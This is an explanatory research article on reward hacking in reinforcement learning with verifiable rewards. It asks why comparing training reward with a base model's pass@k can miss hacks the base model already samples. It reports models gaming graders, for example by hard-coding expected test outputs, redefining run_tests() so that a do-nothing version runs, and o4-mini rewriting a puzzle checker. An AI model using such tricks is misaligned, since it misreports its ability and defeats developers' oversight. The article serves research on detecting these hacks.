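# Reward hacks that a base model already samples, and why its pass@k can fail to reveal them

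## What is a base model's pass@k, and why compare a training reward with it?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program randomly draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers. Out of a hundred answers to a hard algebra problem, perhaps three are right, sixty repeat the same mistake, and the rest are various other wrong answers. Developers build such models in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning on worked examples often follows, and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more probable. The starting model is the model just before the RL run. Strictly,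 it is a base model only if pretraining is the only training it has had, though researchers often write "base" for any starting model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the rating comes from an automatic check. For mathematics, the check usually compares the answer with a known one. For programming, it is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the check returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and training seeks the highest average reward over a set of prompts. No person has to label the answers, which makes the method easy to scale, and no person has to read them either. The training grader is the check whose result becomes the reward.

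Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer scores about +2.65 and the seven others about −0.38 each, so the update moves probability towards the accepted answer and away from the rest. If the grader rejects all eight, or accepts all eight, every score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing in that round. Groups without an accepted answer are common on hard prompts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that when one answer in a hundred is correct, 92.3% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. RL of this kind therefore depends on answers that the model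 already produces at least occasionally.

A reward hack is an answer that the training grader accepts although it does not do the intended task. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, and the visible unit tests call it on [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A program that checks for those two inputs and returns [1, 2, 3] or [4, 5] passes every test without sorting anything. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of AI agents' runs on standard task sets, includes a case of hard-coded output among its reward hacks. A grader that is itself a language model can accept even simpler hacks. In an experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained against a small language-model verifier began writing a single character such as "{", or long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier marked these answers correct. After about 450 training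 iterations, the reward had diverged widely from the grades given by GPT-4o, a stronger model that the experimenters used only for comparison.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) turns the definition into a test that does not depend on intent. A sample is a hack if it earns the training reward but fails once the experimenter removes the loophole. The benchmark audit is stricter, and counts an unearned pass as a hack only if the evidence indicates that the model exploited the grader, rather than that a weak grader accepted a wrong answer. The distinction makes no difference to an RL update, because both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1 and become more probable.

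### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the probability that a stated grader accepts at least one of k sampled answers to a problem. If the grader accepts a single answer with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k also reflects very rare successes. For example, pass@256 is about 0.92 for a problem with p = 0.01 and about 0.025 for one with p = 0.0001. A model's pass@k on a problem set is the average over the problems.

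Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators sample n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the m answers that the grader accepts. The unbiased estimator, which Yue and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers, drawn from the n, that contain no accepted answer. Take ten samples with two accepted, and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them miss both accepted ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula gives 0.49 instead, and over many repetitions that shortcut comes out too low. When fewer than k of the n answers are rejects, every set of k must include an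 accepted one and the estimate is 1.

### How pass@k came to be read as a ceiling

Suppose that RL can only make more frequent what the starting model already samples. If the grader accepts one in fifty of the model's answers to a prompt, training can in principle raise the accepted share to nearly 100%. If it accepts none in several hundred tries, almost every group of samples receives only zero rewards, which gives training nothing to learn from. A perfect run would therefore end with an average reward equal to the share of prompts on which the starting model can sample at least one accepted answer in a large number of tries, which is what pass@k measures at large k. When the grader returns only 0 or 1, the average training reward is a pass@1, so it is on the same scale as pass@k.

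Yue and colleagues provided the evidence for this reading. They compared starting models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families, and plotted pass@k against k. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the starting model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. The RL model's answers were also probable under the starting model, though that comparison covered only two problems.

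The same paper treats the starting model's pass@256 as an upper bound and subtracts the RL model's pass@1 from it to get what it calls the sampling-efficiency gap. On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, GRPO reached a pass@1 of 25.1% against a bound of 69.1%, a reported gap of 43.9 points. The gap stayed above 40 points for all six algorithms tested. Longer training narrowed the gap on the training problems, where pass@1 rose from 9.9% before RL to 26.1% after 150 steps and 42.5% after 450. That was still far below the starting model's pass@256 of 67.2%, and the RL model's pass@256 fell to 64.3% over the same run.

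Zhou attributes the slippage to groups with no correct answers. A correct answer that turns up once in several hundred tries rarely enters a group of eight, so nothing reinforces it. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts change the shared parameters and make the model's output less varied, so the rare answer can vanish before training rewards it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that RL can raise accuracy by changing few tokens. They generated text with a starting model and substituted the RL model's top token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems.

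The ceiling is still empirical. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a model of this type, sampled without restrictions, gives every finite text some positive probability, so no correct answer is impossible, though it may be too rare to appear in the samples. The ceiling therefore depends on k, and anyone who quotes it has to state k.

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether RL can lift a model above that ceiling. Wu and colleagues tracked individual questions and found that ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long RL training, solved 48 that its starting model had never solved but failed 175 that the starting model had. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models and found that newly reachable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics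 problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after the answers were resampled or read. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained only on problems with no success in eight tries and raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. They argue that ordinary RLVR also makes new problems solvable, but that losses on other problems hide these gains in the average. For agents that act over many turns, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that the RL model was ahead as k grew, provided it had enough turns. The evidence that the pass@k curves cross is also weaker than the plots suggest. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public RL models at customary length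 limits and found that only one met a strict statistical criterion, and that one narrowly, although two of four models did cross in a cleaner test with longer answers. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes much of the conflict to how well the starting model already fits the task. That seems the most plausible explanation, and it makes the ceiling a fair rule of thumb for well-practised mathematics but a less reliable one for unfamiliar or interactive work.

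### The ceiling check and its two errors

A developer can learn little from a rising reward alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real improvement and exploitation of the grader's errors grow together during training, and both raise the reward. The starting model's pass@k gives the developer a fixed baseline to compare the reward with.

The ceiling check compares the average reward during training with the starting model's pass@k at a large k, which is computed before training by sampling and grading many answers to each of the same prompts. If the reward climbs above this ceiling, there is reason to suspect a reward hack. RL that only makes existing answers more frequent could not raise the reward above the ceiling, so the model must be producing something new, and a newly found flaw in the grader is often a more likely explanation than a leap in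 ability. Yue and colleagues used pass@k as an upper bound to rate algorithms, not to catch hacks. Their own GRPO run would have passed the check, with a reward of 42.5% under a ceiling of 67.2%.

The check can go wrong in two ways. One is a false alarm, in which the reward passes the ceiling because the model has become more able. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, shows how this could happen. With 256 tries per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With only eight tries, the RL model reached 88.2%, which is higher than the starting model's score with 256. If the grader is sound, the RL model scored above the ceiling because it had become more able.

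A model can gain new ability during training without being flagged, because the check compares its success rate in one try with the base model's pass@k. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model through RL on school mathematics. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but its pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, still more than 30 points below the base model's pass@256.

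Many false alarms would instead come from measuring the ceiling badly, for example with too small a k. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues report that the RL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one try and the starting model 12%, while both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. If every question had the same 12% success rate, the ceiling at k = 8 would be about 64%, and a 96% success rate achieved without hacking would look suspicious. A length limit can also make pass@k understate what the starting model could solve, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. In Chen Yang's data, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers but 12.2% of those from one of its RL-trained versions. The comparison needs the same prompts and length limit for both measurements, and a reward without bonuses for format or brevity, which would put it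 on a different scale from pass@k.

Outside help during training can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) mixed a few worked solutions from a teacher model into training. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. For such a run, the check's premise that training only makes existing answers more frequent does not hold.

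The opposite error is a missed hack, in which the model adopts a hack during training but the reward stays below the ceiling, so the comparison doesn't flag it. This is worse than a false alarm, which only leads someone to read a batch of answers and find them sound. After a missed hack, the developer has a model that is good at satisfying the grader and no warning of a problem. The risk is greatest when the starting model already hacks. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the grader accepted 69.5% of answers before RL and 99.4% after it, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks made up 56.2% of the accepted answers before RL, so a pass@k computed from the same grader's verdicts would have counted them as successes.

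A base model's pass@k depends on the grader that decides which samples pass, so comparing a training reward with it requires knowing which grader was used. Yue and colleagues worried that lucky guesses could count as successes in mathematics, so they read some of the reasoning by hand. For programming they relied on the unit tests, arguing that guesswork almost never passes them all. But a program that returns the tests' expected outputs passes without luck. If a base model writes such a program once in a hundred tries, its pass@256 is 92% on a problem it may be unable to solve.

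## Why does the comparison miss a hack the base model already samples?

A sampled answer to a prompt can be correct, with probability c, a hack that the training grader accepts, with probability h, or an answer that the grader rejects. If the grader accepts every correct answer, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* assumes in its analysis, the grader accepts a sample with probability c + h. The average reward on the prompt is also c + h, regardless of how much of it comes from correct answers and how much from hacks.

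When the training grader marks the starting model's samples, the ceiling on this prompt is therefore

1 − (1 − c − h)^k.

A perfect reference grader would accept the correct answers and nothing else, which gives a lower figure, the true ceiling:

1 − (1 − c)^k.

Suppose the starting model solves the problem once in 500 tries (c = 0.002) and hacks the grader once in 100 (h = 0.01). (These rates are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples.) With k = 256, the ceiling is about 0.95 under the training grader, and the true ceiling is about 0.40. If RL brings the reward to 0.90, it is still below the training grader's ceiling and raises no suspicion, even though it is 50 points above the true ceiling.

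The difference between the two ceilings, (1 − c)^k − (1 − c − h)^k, is the probability that k tries contain a hack and no correct answer. Here it is 0.55, so in more than half of all sets of 256 samples, the training grader would credit the starting model with a solution it had not produced.

A reward above the true ceiling on a single prompt does not prove hacking. The ceiling is the chance that the starting model finds a correct answer in k tries. Once training has rewarded one correct answer, it can in principle make that answer the model's usual one, and the reward can then approach 1. The ceiling therefore limits only the average reward over many such prompts. Given 1,000 prompts with these rates and 256 tries at each, the starting model would find a correct answer to about 401 of them. If training without hacking then taught the model to answer all 401 perfectly, and no others, the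 average reward would be about 0.40, so an average of 0.90 would need another explanation.

### How the result depends on k

Whether a reward of 0.90 looks suspicious depends on k. The table gives both ceilings for c = 0.002 and h = 0.01.

| k | Ceiling under the training grader | True ceiling | Which ceilings does a reward of 0.90 exceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.02 | both |
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.12 | both |
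| 256 | 0.95 | 0.40 | the true ceiling only |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.87 | the true ceiling only |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.98 | neither |

At k = 64, comparing the run with even the training grader's ceiling would raise an alarm, but not because of hacking. A prompt with c = 0.012 and no hacks has the same ceiling, and a run that reached 0.90 on it without hacking would look just as suspicious. From k = 191 upwards, the training grader's ceiling is above 0.90 and the alarm stops, although the true ceiling stays below 0.90 until k reaches 1,151. After that, even a perfect reference grader no longer helps, because the starting model is very likely to find a correct answer among so many samples. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

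A sensible k is close to the number of answers per prompt that training will sample, because an answer that is never sampled cannot earn a reward. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. That is about 230 answers per problem, close to their k of 256. This rule is only approximate, because learning on one prompt can make a rare answer to another prompt more common before it is first sampled.

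### Idealised training keeps the mix of accepted answers

The ceilings show how much reward honest answers could explain, but not what training does with the hacks. For an idealised form of RL there is an exact result. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved: it is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximises this objective is

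new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 0 or 1, every accepted answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and every rejected answer gets 1/Z. The accepted answers therefore keep their proportions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe such training as a filter, and show that it leaves the share of hacks among each prompt's accepted answers unchanged for every positive β.

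The reward depends only on the total probability of accepted answers. The divergence splits into one term for changing that total and another for changing the proportions within the accepted and rejected groups. Changing the proportions would increase the divergence without increasing the reward, so the optimum leaves them unchanged. In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that this reweighting is the closest to the starting model of all the distributions that reach a given reward on a prompt.

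In the example, hacks make up 83% (0.01/0.012) of the accepted answers both before and after training. Raising the reward from 0.012 to 0.90 requires exp(1/β) to be 741, so β is about 0.15. After dividing by Z, each accepted answer is 75 times as probable as before, so the reward of 0.90 consists of 0.75 from hacks and 0.15 from correct answers. Lowering β further can push the reward towards 1, but the correct rate cannot exceed one in six.

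The model has still improved at the task, with its correct rate rising from 0.2% to 15%. A developer who tested it on problems with a sound grader would see this improvement and might conclude that the reward came from correct solutions. But under ideal reweighting, the correct rate on a prompt always rises with the reward, so the test score can improve even when most of the reward comes from hacks.

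The result carries over to an idealised GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward of 0 or 1, but without the clipping that normally limits the size of an update. If each round finds the exact optimum, the new model is again the starting model with the probabilities of accepted answers multiplied by one factor and those of rejected answers by another. The factors change each round with the current acceptance rate, which settles above its starting value. Mroueh treats accepted answers as successes, but the formula does not distinguish an accepted hack from an accepted correct answer.

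### Where GRPO departs from the ideal

Real training runs can do worse than ideal reweighting, which never lowers the correct rate on any prompt. In the language-model run from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the share of correct answers fell to almost nothing as the reward rose.

Many runs have no KL penalty. Yue and colleagues removed it from their comparison of algorithms, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment with coding models, also trained without one. Ordinary gradient steps then favour whichever accepted answer is already more frequent, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. For a single prompt, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of p₁/p₂ grows at the rate (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two accepted answers and V is the total acceptance rate. The ratio therefore keeps growing in favour of the more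 probable answer, and its growth slows only when the grader accepts nearly everything. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives that, in the limit, the type of accepted answer that was most probable at the start ends up with all the probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduced this concentration in a small simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs.

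This effect can be large. Suppose that the hack in the example is always the same text, the correct answer is always the same text too, every rejected text has negligible probability, and each text has its own adjustable parameter. Following the gradient until the reward reaches 0.90 then lowers the correct rate from 0.2% to about 0.03%, whereas ideal reweighting would raise it to 15%. But the result depends on the probabilities of individual texts, not on the totals c and h. If the hacks were a hundred different programs with a probability of 0.0001 each, the single correct answer at 0.002 would be the most frequent accepted text, and training would favor it over the hacks.

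GRPO also scores answers within small groups. With eight answers per group, only about 9% of groups in the example contain an accepted answer, and 83% of those contain hacks but no correct answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that on hard prompts an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it receives a large positive score. A few early groups can therefore make hacks more likely before any correct answer has appeared.

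The ideal result also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Li and colleagues studied the consequences in a small transformer trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, where they could compute the probability of all 100 possible answers exactly. The grader accepted the right product and one designated wrong number for each problem. Hacks initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. Under GRPO with groups of eight, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong number, and rose by about 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. Training on a problem where the grader accepts a number raises that number's probability on every problem, while training on problems where the grader rejects it lowers that probability. In a separate run where every problem had its own copy of the network, the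 change no longer depended on whether the problems shared a wrong number.

A strong KL penalty restored the original proportions in this experiment, as the theory predicts. Where each problem had its own wrong number, it also lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because training without the penalty had shifted the proportions away from hacks. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, the experimenters had planted the wrong answers, and whether the share of hacks rose or fell depended partly on the learning rate. Results from language models conflict on whether RL merely carries over the base model's hacks or amplifies them, and Li and colleagues offer their mechanism only as a hypothesis to explain the conflict.

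*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a related model of strategies that work across prompts, in which a strategy's weight grows exponentially with its average success over the whole training set. Liu applies the model to ways of solving problems, but the same formula can describe a hack. If the grader accepts a hard-coding trick on 60% of prompts and an honest method on 20%, the trick's weight grows relative to the honest method's, even on prompts where both earn a reward. The most worrying hacks are then the general-purpose ones, which a single prompt's c and h do not identify.

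### Hacks on prompts that the base model can also solve

A perfect reference grader makes the ceiling accurate, but the comparison can still fail. If the starting model honestly solves a prompt once in 20 tries (c = 0.05), the true ceiling at k = 256 is 0.999998. The reward cannot be higher than 1, so it cannot measurably exceed this ceiling. Training could replace every correct answer with a hack, and the comparison would still not detect it.

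This can happen even under ideal reweighting. If h = 0.25 on the same prompt, hacks outnumber correct answers by five to one, as they did with c = 0.002 and h = 0.01. A reward of 0.90 again consists of 0.75 from hacks and 0.15 from correct answers. On the harder prompt, the hacking was detectable because the reward exceeded the true ceiling of 0.40. Here the model behaves the same way after training, but the ceiling doesn't reveal the hacking, because the starting model could have earned the same reward with correct answers alone.

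This can happen even on hard prompts. At k = 256, a correct rate of 0.9%, or about one answer in 112, puts the true ceiling at 0.90. With a larger k, it can happen on still more prompts. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, which allowed thousands of tries per question, the starting model solved 1,411 of 1,547 mathematics questions at least once. A model that earned a reward of 0.90 on those questions entirely by hacking would still be below the average ceiling of 0.91.

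### Regrading the trained model's answers

Running the reference grader on the trained model's answers as well reveals such hacks. The grader's acceptance rate is the trained model's correct rate, and subtracting it from the training reward gives the hack rate. For both prompts with a five-to-one ratio, the hack rate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. This calculation does not involve k, and it works just as well on a prompt the starting model can solve.

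*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a general argument for why some such outside information is necessary. It considers two worlds with the same prompts, starting model, training grader and algorithm, where every accepted answer is correct in one world but some are hacks in the other. Because the updates don't depend on correctness, the training records have the same statistical distribution in both worlds. No monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the worlds, even if it has every sample, probability and gradient. The same limit applies to a ceiling computed from the training grader's verdicts, even with a larger k or more careful statistics.

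The reward can reveal little about true accuracy, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They compared two repairs to a faulty grader, each of which removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed an error that all the problems shared, and the other removed errors specific to single problems. The reward ended at 0.973 or higher under both repairs, but true accuracy was higher after the repair of the shared error, by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 points at a larger one.

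Regrading can run alongside training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened graders while an exact grader scored every sampled answer, which showed the gap between the reward and the true score at each step. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* made a similar comparison in medicine and science, using the language model GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the score from a separate panel of graders rose much less and then levelled off.

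Comparing the reward with the true ceiling instead tests whether the starting model's honest answers, made more frequent, could account for a reward this high. In the example with c = 0.002, if honest success could not exceed 0.40 on average, hacks would have to supply at least 0.50 of the 0.90. This is a lower bound on the real figure of 0.75, but it requires no regrading after training starts. A developer whose reference grader is a slow test suite or a human expert can grade the starting model's samples once and then watch the ordinary reward.

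Regrading measures the amount of hacking directly, but showing where the hacks came from also requires samples from the starting model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* does a simple version of this by drawing 16 samples per task from the starting model and grading each with two sets of tests. Among the samples that pass the training tests, the share that fail the other tests estimates h/(c + h) for that task. Sixteen samples are enough for common hacks, but they would contain a hack with h = 0.01 only 15% of the time.

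The true ceiling can also be compared with the trained model's correct rate. A rate well above the ceiling would suggest a new ability, or errors in the reference grader that the model has also learned to exploit. If regrading is practical throughout training, it is the better test for hacking, and the ceiling is mainly useful for judging whether the honest gains are new.

### Per-prompt and averaged ceilings

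Developers usually compare averages over a whole training set, where prompts with rewards below their true ceiling can offset hacked prompts with rewards above it. Suppose that half the prompts have c = 0.002 and h = 0.01, and reach a reward of 0.90, which is 50 percentage points above their true ceiling of 0.40. The other half have c = 0.05 and no hacks, and reach an honest reward of 0.45 against a ceiling of 1. The average reward is 0.675 and the average true ceiling is 0.70, so the comparison doesn't reveal the hacking even with a perfect reference grader.

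In real runs, the margin can be large enough to hide a hack. Yue and colleagues' GRPO run ended almost 25 points below its ceiling. Even if the model had earned nothing on one problem in five and then learned to hack all of them, its average would have risen by only 20 points and stayed below the ceiling.

Average accuracy can also hide prompts where hacks have replaced honest answers that the starting model could produce. If the correct rate rises from 5% to 60% on half the prompts and falls from 5% to zero on the other half because hacks replace honest answers, average accuracy still rises from 5% to 30%. Subtracting that 30% from the average reward would give the total amount of hacking, but wouldn't show which prompts had lost their honest solutions. Liu proves that even without hacks, if each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, every gain in average pass@1 lowers the success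 rate on at least one prompt. In a small real example from Wu and colleagues, an RL-trained model and its starting model each solved 12 of 50 language questions, but only 10 of the questions were the same.

Applying the pass@k formula to an average success rate overstates the ceiling, because pass@k rises steeply as the success rate increases from zero and then flattens. If half the prompts have c = 0.05 and half have c = 0, averaging the per-prompt ceilings at k = 256 gives 0.50, while applying the formula to the average rate of 0.025 gives 0.998.

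Pooling can also cause the opposite error, making training appear to have changed the mix of answers when it has not. For example, hacks might be 10% of accepted answers on a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.60, and 83% on a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.012. Hacks are then 11% of all accepted answers, because nearly all of those answers come from the first prompt. Ideal reweighting brings both rewards close to 1, so the two prompts count equally and the pooled share rises to 47%, although the share on each prompt has not changed. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect causes a drift of 5.7 points in their multiplication problems, so they report the hack share for each prompt separately.

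Figures for single prompts are noisy, particularly when correct answers are rare. Developers can instead group prompts by how often the starting model solves them under the reference grader. On prompts it almost never solves, the true ceiling is low, so a high reward is easy to notice. On the rest, the ceiling is too close to 1 to be useful, and developers do better to regrade the trained model's answers.

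## How often do coding models hack before reinforcement learning, and what does training do to that rate?

The worked examples so far used hypothetical starting hack rates such as 1%. Measured rates in coding depend heavily on the model and the loophole. Some are far lower than 1%, and others are high. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models with RL on coding tasks where they can cheat. It notes that before this training, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b often hacked on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of single-turn tasks.

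Most models in these experiments, including gpt-oss-20b, were tuned by their developers after pretraining, so they are not base models in the strict sense. Tuning can raise the hack rate, by teaching a hack through a few bad examples, or lower it, so a rate measured on a tuned model does not carry over to the pretrained-only model behind it. Several of the experiments use Qwen3-4B, which is also tuned; the pretrained-only version is called Qwen3-4B-Base.

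### A loophole that lets a model replace its tests

The lowest well-documented starting rate comes from an environment built on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The environment has 992 training problems and 113 test problems, all medium or hard. In each prompt, the model is asked for a solution and told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate it. The model isn't shown that function or told that it may change it.

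The loophole is that the model's code can define its own run_tests(). In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so the environment calls the model's version instead of the one with the real test cases. A program that returns 0 for every input can earn the full reward if its run_tests() does nothing. A developer could create the same loophole by mistake, for example by loading the tests and then running the model's code in the same session.

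The environment's developers label each response by whether it passes the ground-truth tests (the full set supplied with the problem), whether it defines run_tests(), and whether it passes its own run_tests(). A response is a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the ground-truth tests. If it defines run_tests() and solves the problem, it counts as correct with an attempted hack. If it fails both sets of tests, it is a failed attempt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses the same labels and adds the three categories to get an attempt rate.

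Before RL, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its responses, with its optional reasoning mode switched off. Because this figure includes attempts, the starting hack rate h is at most 0.09%. The developers also tried other loopholes, including two in which the prompt displayed the test function and asked the model to return it with the solution. Qwen3-4B exploited those at a noticeable rate before any RL. The developers chose to concentrate on the overwriting loophole partly because its starting rate was so low, as they wanted to study a behaviour that training produces. The 0.09% is therefore weak evidence of how common hacks are in coding environments generally.

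### What 0.09% means over 1,024 samples

Suppose that every attempt is a successful hack and that every prompt has the same rate. The chance of at least one hack in 1,024 samples is then

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1,024 ≈ 0.60.

At k = 256 the chance is about 0.21. On a problem that the starting model cannot solve at all, these two numbers are also the ceilings under the training grader. So with a large enough k, a hack that seems negligibly rare in single answers can give the model credit for more than half of the problems it cannot solve.

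The 60% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all prompts have the same hack rate. If one prompt in ten had a hack rate of 0.9% and the others had none, the average rate would still be 0.09%. But the model would almost certainly hack the vulnerable prompts within 1,024 tries and never hack the rest, so the average chance of a hack would be 10%. Unequal rates always lower this average chance, which is also why applying the pass@k formula to an average success rate overstates the ceiling. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reuse the loophole and draw 1,024 samples for each prompt, which lets them rank prompts by hack rate.

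The rate is also uncertain. The developers sampled ten answers to each of the 113 test problems, and one attempted hack among those 1,130 answers would be a rate of 0.09%. If the figure comes from that sample, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.49%. The chance of at least one hack in 1,024 tries could then be anywhere from 2% to 99%, even if all prompts were equally likely to produce a hack.

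However, a training run does not need a hack on every prompt, because an update on one problem also affects the others. Each step of the LeetCode runs generated 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 problems. At the starting rate, 80 steps would produce about 18 attempted hacks somewhere in the training set.

### The rise during RL

In every run the developers observed with the loophole open and no countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked in about 79% of their responses to the test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests, so they attempted the hack in about 93% of responses, a thousand times the starting rate. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of their responses, so the increase came from rewarding the loophole and not from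 RL on programming in general.

In some hacks, the replacement function returned immediately or printed the test values without checking them. In others, the model wrote wrong test cases that matched its own wrong program, or hard-coded a few answers and tested only those. The prompt's wording also affected the hack rate. When the prompt explained that the real function raises an error if any test fails, the final rate was about 21%, though the developers ran that version only once.

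Ideal reweighting would have kept hacks rare wherever the model could already solve the problem. Before RL, Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of its attempts at the test problems, so hacks made up less than 1% of the answers that the training grader would have accepted. After RL, they made up at least 79%. Part of this change could come from problems that the starting model never solved, where only a hack can earn the reward. But the trained models also replaced the tests on problems they could solve. In one set of runs in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the hack attempt rate on held-out LeetCode problems was 90% to 99%, whether the problems were easy or hard. The strict hack rate was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third than on the easiest, because attempts on the hardest problems more often accompanied a wrong solution.

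These runs had learned to replace the tests on almost any problem, which fits the earlier explanation that a hack spreads through shared parameters when it works across many prompts. The hack rate understates how far this behaviour has spread, because a reference grader that runs only the ground-truth tests counts a correct program as correct even if it also replaces the test function. In the original environment, some runs later stopped producing these correct solutions and produced hacks without a correct solution instead.

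For a hack this rare, the ceiling check could still work on problems that the starting model cannot solve. If the model hacks these problems at its average rate, the ceiling at k = 256 is 0.21, and a reward near 0.9 would be well above it.

### Hacks that come from fine-tuning

A starting model's hacks must come from its earlier training. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced one source by planting hacks in a model through fine-tuning and then following them through RL. Their environment uses an arithmetic puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target, each used exactly once. The model receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other with a function that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, rewrite the checking function, or change the puzzle into an easier one.

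The proxy reward is 1 if the returned files pass their own check. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, which a separate program can verify exactly. A hack is an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. During RL, the proxy reward serves as the training grader, and the model also receives a small reward for correct formatting. The experimenters use the true reward only for measurement, as a nearly perfect reference grader.

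To build the fine-tuning data, the experimenters collected about 16,000 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the proxy check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but when it could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the check so that its answer would always pass. The filter could not remove these hacks because it relied on the same check that o4-mini had rewritten.

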